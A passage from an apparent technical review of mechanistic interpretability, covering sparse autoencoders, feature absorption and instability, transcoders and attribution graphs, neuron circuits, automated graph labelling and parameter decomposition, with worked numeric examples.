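The vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the candidate feature directions. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|\mathbf{v}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity so that only a few latents are active on any one input. This term includes the length of $\mathbf{v}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

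The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. Take an activation that consists of one feature with strength $a$ along a direction of length 1, and a latent with exactly that direction. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or at 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 gets a latent of strength 2.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 gets nothing. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but shrinks the remaining ones more and loses more weak features. Later designs avoid the shrinkage. TopK autoencoders, for example, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ highest latents for each token, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent.

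The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so in principle each overlapping feature can have its own entry. But the encoder is only a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it has the same limits as the ReLU readout in the earlier example of three features in a plane. With the dictionary $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$, it recovers A exactly when only A is active, but when A and B are both active, the rebuilt activation is half as long as the original. So dictionary learning can undo superposition only to the extent that few overlapping features are active together.

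Bricken and colleagues (2023) showed that the method could find interpretable latents in a transformer with one layer. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues showed that it also worked on a large model, with their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Strengthening this latent made the model write about the bridge. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how common the concept was and on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check how well the latents matched the model's computation. Much of the later research has been about these problems.

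### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, several narrow latents, such as separate ones for plural people and plural objects, replace one general latent. In *absorption*, which is harder to notice, a latent seems to stand for a general feature but doesn't activate in particular cases because a more specific latent activates instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages a latent to stay inactive on some inputs where its feature is present. For example, the word "short" always begins with S. Suppose the features "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" each add a vector of length 1, and the two vectors are at right angles. Two separate latents then have a total strength of 2. One latent along the diagonal rebuilds the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The "begins with S" latent is then inactive on "short".

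*A is for Absorption* (2024) used first letters as a test because the right answer is always known. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that the test takes the latents that best identify a letter and counts the cases where they miss it but a linear probe detects it. If adding another latent clearly improves detection, the feature has split. None of the public SAEs for Google's Gemma models did as well as the linear probe. In one case study, a more specific latent carried the causal effect of the first letter while the general latent for that letter was inactive. An attribution method that scored only the general latent would have missed this effect.

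Changing how autoencoders are trained can reduce absorption. *Matryoshka* autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each dictionary to rebuild the activation by itself, so general latents cannot depend on specific ones to cover exceptions. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced absorption of first-letter features in Gemma 2 from 0.49 to 0.05, while the variance explained fell by two percentage points. In tests on board-game models, however, they did no better than other designs.

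### Unstable latents and the unexplained remainder

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. On one MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with dictionaries of 131,000 had only 30% of their latents in common. If a dictionary contained the model's true features, training it again should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, without assuming it lists the features the model uses.

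Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activation and predict the next token. The unstable latents matter little individually, and together they lie in small subspaces that do reappear. For instance, different runs seem to find the same plane but with different axes. This makes the instability less worrying for the dictionary as a whole, but someone who explains a behaviour with one particular latent still needs to check that it is stable.

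More training data also makes latents more reproducible, long after the reconstruction has stopped improving much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of the latents closely matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary, compared with 29% when training used 50 million tokens.

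Every dictionary also leaves part of the activation unexplained. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this was up to 35% of the variance. Larger dictionaries reduce it only slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share for a dictionary of $n$ latents as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 latents to about a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary would get below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation, and nobody knows what causes it. Part of the remainder may be dense structure that no sparse combination can represent, and some may come from curved features that a dictionary can only approximate with many straight pieces.

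A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. In a study by Braun and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster around a single high-variance direction. Ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When the researchers trained the SAE to preserve the output as well, it had only two latents there.

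### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that scores well has found real features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200.

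They then turned to Gemma 2 and Llama 3, where the true features are unknown, and compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose training they had restricted. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third froze the encoder instead. These are the headline scores:

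| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a city but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Dictionaries could still learn a great deal when their directions had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that meets the 0.8 restriction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting direction. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but the fixed directions still matched the trained ones at detecting concepts, with a score of 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, some will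 correlate with almost any concept by chance.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself and found latents about as interpretable as those of a trained model. Since a random model has learned nothing, its latents must partly reflect patterns in the text. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, other interpretability researchers accept the result but attribute part of it to the automated procedure that describes and scores the latents.

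In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both measures ablate latents and check whether the effects are selective. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries outscored one that had the exact feature strengths.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of the evaluations and not a verdict on SAEs. Random directions also fail a test in Makelov and colleagues' indirect-object experiments, where dictionaries with a frozen decoder did markedly worse when the researchers could edit only a few latents. SAEs trained on text from that task performed nearly as well as directions found with labels. SAEs trained on general text did worse, though they also received less tuning.

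When labels are available, simpler methods are usually better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained probes on SAE latents in four difficult settings, including scarce data and wrong labels. According to Shi and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average in all four. Wu and colleagues also found that prompting, fine-tuning and difference of means beat SAEs at steering a model. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Without labelled data, Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and changing those latents changed the model's output. Researchers can then test these candidates with labelled examples and interventions.

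### Reading a feature and showing that the model uses it

A probe can detect a property that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Linear probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in the Pythia models that detect French text, and ablated them. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

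The same problem affects the choice of SAE latents. Researchers often pick the latents whose activity best predicts a behaviour, then ablate or strengthen them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations cannot in general determine what the intervention will do. Suppose two coordinates are always equal on ordinary inputs, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first alone has no effect. Observing more such inputs would not help, because the coordinates never differ on them.

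The gradient does distinguish the two coordinates, because it is zero along the first. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared the gradient forecast used in attribution patching with predictions from linear probes on four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. When they ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed, while the probe did so in 17–35%.

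Random guessing would get half of these right, but the probe's figure is so low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it missed latents that were active only on earlier ones. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the latents for which the gradient predicted a clear one. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

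In one example, which Guo and colleagues chose after seeing the results, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked highest by correlation barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient's estimate was close in both cases. Across 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the latent with the largest steering effect 16 times, the correlational method that had selected the candidates did so 3 times, and the probe did so once.

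The gradient is a local estimate. At five times a latent's highest observed activation, it was off by more than half for most latents. It also predicts the whole effect of changing a direction, which includes any effect on other features that overlap with it. A correct prediction shows that the direction affects the output, but not that it stands for the feature in its label.

### Comparing the methods on known variables

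The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a second track that tests directions by intervention. For each task, Mueller and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm and measured how often swapping the proposed directions produced the output the algorithm predicts. DAS learned its own directions. For neurons and SAE latents, a learned mask determined which ones to swap. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best entry in the 2025 shared task in the last column.

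| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation | 2025 shared task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a list | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 | 81 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 70 |
| Carrying a one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 | 53 |

DAS did best, as expected, because it trains its directions on the measure itself. Latents did no better than neurons (here, single coordinates of the activation). This comparison is more informative because both used the same kind of mask. The SAEs were public and trained on general text, so the result may not apply to dictionaries made for a particular task.

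No method handled the carry well, and in Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance. The models may not add by carrying a one, or they may represent the carry in a way that a set of directions can't capture.

The shared task partly tested the second possibility. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered two extensions of DAS that pass the activation through nonlinear functions during training. One used a small neural network, and the other used only a function that limits large values. Both improved the scores for cities by 8 to 12 percentage points, and they differed very little from each other. The team entered only the simpler version for the carry, and it did no better than ordinary DAS.

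Arad and colleagues warn that higher scores from such methods need extra checks. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can appear to find almost any variable in a model, even one the model doesn't have, because the map can learn to compute the variable itself. Linear directions are much less prone to this error, but they miss features that are curved.

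## Building circuits from features

A dictionary of directions lists candidates for what a model represents, but it does not show how one leads to another. Researchers therefore also build circuits that use the dictionary's latents as nodes. Heads and neurons can serve as nodes too, but each often has several functions. If a latent stands for one feature, its label also explains what its node contributes to the circuit. Any split, absorbed or unstable latents in the dictionary carry over into the circuit.

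### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer in Pythia-70M. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of latents plus a leftover, so they could treat each latent and leftover as a node without changing what the model computes. They used integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on their measure of the behaviour, kept the nodes above a threshold, and selected edges in a similar way.

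On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison is biased towards latents, because each leftover is a whole vector but counts as only one node. When the researchers removed the residual stream's leftovers, even large circuits recovered much less of the behaviour.

They also examined a smaller circuit by hand, for prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to the end of it. This is a readable account of how the model avoids making the verb agree with "managers", but the 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

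### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

Edges between SAE latents are hard to interpret when an MLP lies between them. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the slope that connects two latents changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by replacing the MLP itself. Their *transcoder* is a wide, sparse network that learns to produce the MLP's output from its input:

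$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on the strengths $\mathbf{z}$. Each latent has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$, which it adds to the residual stream. At a single token position, latent $s$ directly contributes

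$$z_s\,(\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t)$$

to the input of a latent $t$ in a later layer. If $\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$ is 0.5, a strength of 4 contributes 2 and a strength of 1 contributes 0.5. Only the strength depends on the prompt, so researchers can read the rest of the connection from the weights.

The same calculation works for the embeddings of input tokens. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest products included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Dunefsky and colleagues could infer this without looking at any text that activated the latent. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so transcoders seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAEs.

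Models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and separate transcoders then produce a near-copy of the latent in each one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder* instead. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for layer $\ell$ is therefore

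$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{z}^{\ell'}$$

For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version merged these into latents in the first layer. Merging makes the graph much easier to follow, but it can also hide a real process. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other, and this was missing from the merged graph. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computing to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

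### A linear model of one prompt

Putting transcoders in place of all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For a research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to avoid trivial cases.)

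Small errors build up from layer to layer, so they construct a more exact *local* replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation steps. Hold both fixed from then on.
2. At each layer and token, record the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. Add this difference back as a constant, called an *error node*.

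The local model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each latent's input is a linear function of the latents before it. Researchers can therefore draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

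$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that pass through no other latent, including routes through attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its input. If a "Texas" latent receives 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error node, its input is 3.5, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built such graphs for a model that also takes images, with one transcoder per layer.

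Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths between them. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are the entries of

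$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output "Austin" receives an input of 3 from a "say Austin" latent and 1 from an error node. Dividing each by their total gives 0.75 and 0.25. If half the input to "say Austin" comes from "Texas", the influence of "Texas" along this path is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the calculation ignores signs, pruning can keep a latent that suppresses the answer as easily as one that supports it.

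The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers usually sort them by hand into *supernodes*, groups of latents that play a similar role on the prompt. In one graph about an acronym, three latents responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the prompt. Grouping also compensates for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single latent was active on all of them. The groups depend on the researcher's judgement, so the simplified diagram is partly that person's interpretation.

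### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the answer with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents. In their graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas" features and "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that does not depend on the "Texas" step.

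To test the graph, the researchers returned to the original model and set each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal strength. They had chosen the groups and labels before seeing the results. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

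Suppression alone could produce a wrong answer by damaging the model. Changing the middle step is a stricter test, because the graph predicts a particular new answer. The researchers took the "California" latents from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The results are good evidence that the model can use the state to find the capital, but they do not measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

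Some of the effects on other latents were guaranteed to agree with the graph. Because a cross-layer latent writes to many layers, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally only after that, with attention weights still frozen. Up to that layer, the direct effect of one latent on another follows from the same linear weights as the graph, so later indirect effects and the final answer provide a more meaningful test. The researchers usually picked the layer with the largest effect, and often had to push latents below zero to change the output much.

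They also tested the method on 20 prompts by ablating every latent in the graph. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablation. But when they applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, their responses increasingly diverged over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

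### What the graph leaves out

A graph built with frozen attention weights shows where information moved but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but omits the step that makes this work, in which attention heads locate the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model recognised that option as correct.

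Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path that reaches one ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

The graph also contains only active latents, although an answer may depend on a latent that stayed inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and these are suppressed by latents for well-known people. The researchers found this suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph for a Michael Jordan prompt alone would normally omit the suppressed latents.

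An attribution graph describes a single prompt. The weights between transcoder latents do not change with the prompt, so in principle they could describe the model in general, but superposition creates unwanted connections that make this difficult. In the 18-layer model, even some of the largest positive weights connected latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Most of these unwanted connections disappear from a single prompt's graph because an inactive latent has $a_s = 0$, but they remain when both latents are active.

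Weighting each connection by how often the two latents it links are active together removes many of the unwanted connections. But it can remove real inhibitory connections, because a latent that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task works better. Among latents active on two-digit addition, those for answers ending in 5 received input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", as expected.

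### Latents near the cutoff

Small changes can also alter which latents are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK autoencoders. A latent's *margin* is how far its score must move before it enters or leaves the top $k$. Suppose $k$ is 2 and an intervention in the previous layer lowers latent Q's score by 0.2:

| Latent | Score before | Score after | Strength before | Strength after | Graph's forecast |
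|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| R | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

The forecast predicts the scores exactly but gets the strengths wrong, because it holds the set of selected latents fixed. Its error in the strengths is 97% as large as the change it was meant to predict.

On five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer selected in 74–89% of cases. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the usual forecast of the resulting changes had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted changes to all the scores and selects the top $k$ again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

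The margin graph predicted the latents better than the usual graph but predicted the model's output worse. Li put each graph's predicted latent strengths back into the model and measured the change in the logit difference for subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the table, the rebuilt activation loses 3 units along Q's direction and gains 2.9 along R's, although the scores barely moved. In the real model, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that part at its old value. Much of the instability therefore comes from how the autoencoder describes the activation, and the model itself is steadier.

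Near-ties also make graphs harder to compare between dictionaries. Li trained autoencoders from different random starting weights and rewrote one run's graph in terms of another run's latents. This recovered 85% of the original graph, measured by squared weights, when the second run's graph kept all its latents, but 47% when it kept only the selected ones. Restoring the 10% of unselected latents closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of that drop.

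Autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU were much less affected, because their latents turn on and off gradually. The usual forecast had an error of only 0.075 on the one such pair Li tested. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use JumpReLU, under which strengths also jump at a threshold, so they could have the same problem, though Li did not test them.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues questioned whether circuits need learned dictionaries. They found nearly perfect circuits of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the same four agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. They used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it.

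Arora and colleagues' results differ from earlier ones partly because of where they measured the neurons. An MLP's neurons write to the residual stream through a matrix called the output projection. If a single active neuron writes $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, its activity occupies one coordinate before the projection and four after it. Using integrated gradients in both cases, they found that circuits measured before the projection were about 100 times smaller than those measured after it.

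This also explains part of the conflict with Marks and colleagues, who used the word "neuron" for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors. The coordinates in their comparison came after the projection, where each one mixes the output of many MLP neurons. Their figure of 1,500 also came from a much smaller model.

Circuits of neurons measured before the projection were only somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers used zero as the baseline instead of counterfactual inputs. Neurons also need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error.

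Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as Lindsey and colleagues' latents. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way the group's label would suggest. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

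These results are strong evidence that a circuit of neurons can be small enough to be useful, but much weaker evidence against superposition. The circuit only has to distinguish singular from plural, so 200 neurons is far from one neuron per feature. Features spread over dozens of neurons each would still give a small circuit if few of them mattered to the task. The test also covers only agreement sentences, so the neurons could be highly polysemantic elsewhere without affecting the score. Even in the Dallas circuit, one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

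The tie with SAEs was also measured only on particular public SAEs, so it could mean that neurons are good units, that these SAEs are poor ones, or both. To test superposition itself, researchers would need to know how many features the layer represents and how much their directions overlap, and the number of neurons in a circuit doesn't show either.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons, but they removed all weakly active neurons first. Arora and colleagues point out that this left out the obvious comparison with the same tracing method run on all the neurons. Until someone makes that comparison, the benefit of cross-layer transcoders over neurons remains uncertain.

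### Labelling the graph automatically

Interpreting a graph by hand can take one to two hours, which limits how many prompts researchers can study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this work for neurons. Their system records how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two values, so neurons with opposite effects tend to end up in different groups. For example, two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.5 get a combined score of 0, whereas a plain average would give 0.2.

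One language model then proposes labels for each group, and another predicts the group's profile from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, automatic labels scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's labels scored 0.78 and 0.65. The automatic labels had an advantage because the system kept the best of 20 attempts at each one.

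The automatic groups also had the expected effects. Llama answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%, which fell to 52.7% when the researchers switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", while the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect. The researchers also tested a prompt from a hurried user with leftover pills, to which Llama gave harmful medical advice 28% of the time. That rate rose to 88% when they switched off a group of neurons that responded to the word "pills" and promoted caution, and fell to 12% when they switched off another that responded to the user's complaint about "ridiculous" advice.

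In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach on Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model short descriptions of the transcoder latents in a graph and asked it to sort them into supernodes. They tested this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The pipeline found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the remaining three, it missed a suitable latent, and in the other, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and strengthening them raised it. Labelling a small graph cost about five cents.

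All 100 questions were designed to need a middle step, so the 97 measures how often the pipeline finds a step that researchers expect, not how often it would invent one. The pipeline also ignores the graph's edges, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to recover the known steps. For a more open-ended search, Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a language model select ten for them to read. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, latents for rivers were active before Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt had not mentioned water. When they let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river latents may reflect planning ahead, but the researchers did not test this with an intervention.

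## Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* splits a model's weights into pieces, each of which should ideally carry out one mechanism. It studies the weights directly because they perform the model's computation, whereas feature directions describe what the model represents. A circuit of transcoder latents does not show which of the model's own weights perform a given computation, because a transcoder imitates an MLP with a wider network of a different form.

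In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. But if all the model's weights are written as one long vector, the fact should correspond to another vector with the same number of entries. Subtracting that vector from the weights should change the output on prompts that use the fact, but not on other prompts. Such a vector can include parts of several heads or layers.

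### One matrix, two splits

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a *rank-one* matrix $u v^\top$. It reads an activation $x$ along one direction and writes along another, since $(u v^\top)x = (v \cdot x)\,u$. Here are two ways to write the same matrix as a sum of two such pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{P} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{R} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{S}$$

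| Input | Full output | From P | From Q | From R | From S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) |

If the matrix only ever receives these inputs, P and Q are the better split, because each input needs only one of them. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), R and S would be better, so the weights alone don't determine the split.

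Braun and colleagues require the pieces to add up to the original weights, each input to need as few pieces as possible, and each piece to be as simple as possible. They call the first requirement "faithfulness", which here refers to the weights rather than the behaviour that survives an ablation. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, which allows for superposition. For example, a matrix that maps features A, B and C to three directions in a plane has rank 2, but it splits naturally into three pieces, one per feature.

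To test whether an input needs a piece, later versions of the method multiply each piece by a mask $m_c$:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

The *causal importance* $g_c$ runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed), and $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every choice of $r$. On the input (1, 1), Q can have an importance of 0 because its mask doesn't affect the output. If S had an importance of 0, the output could fall anywhere between (3, 1) and (4, 4), so S must count as needed.

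A decomposition should be tested with some of the unneeded pieces partly on, because switching them all off together is easier but too weak a test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake decomposition with one invented piece for every training text. Each piece reproduces the right output for its own text, and one extra piece makes the total correct. This lookup table passes when all the unneeded pieces are off, but fails when some of them are partly on.

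### From toy models to a language model

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered on each input, then trained the top $k$ pieces to reproduce the output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models: a model of superposition, one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread each function over several layers.

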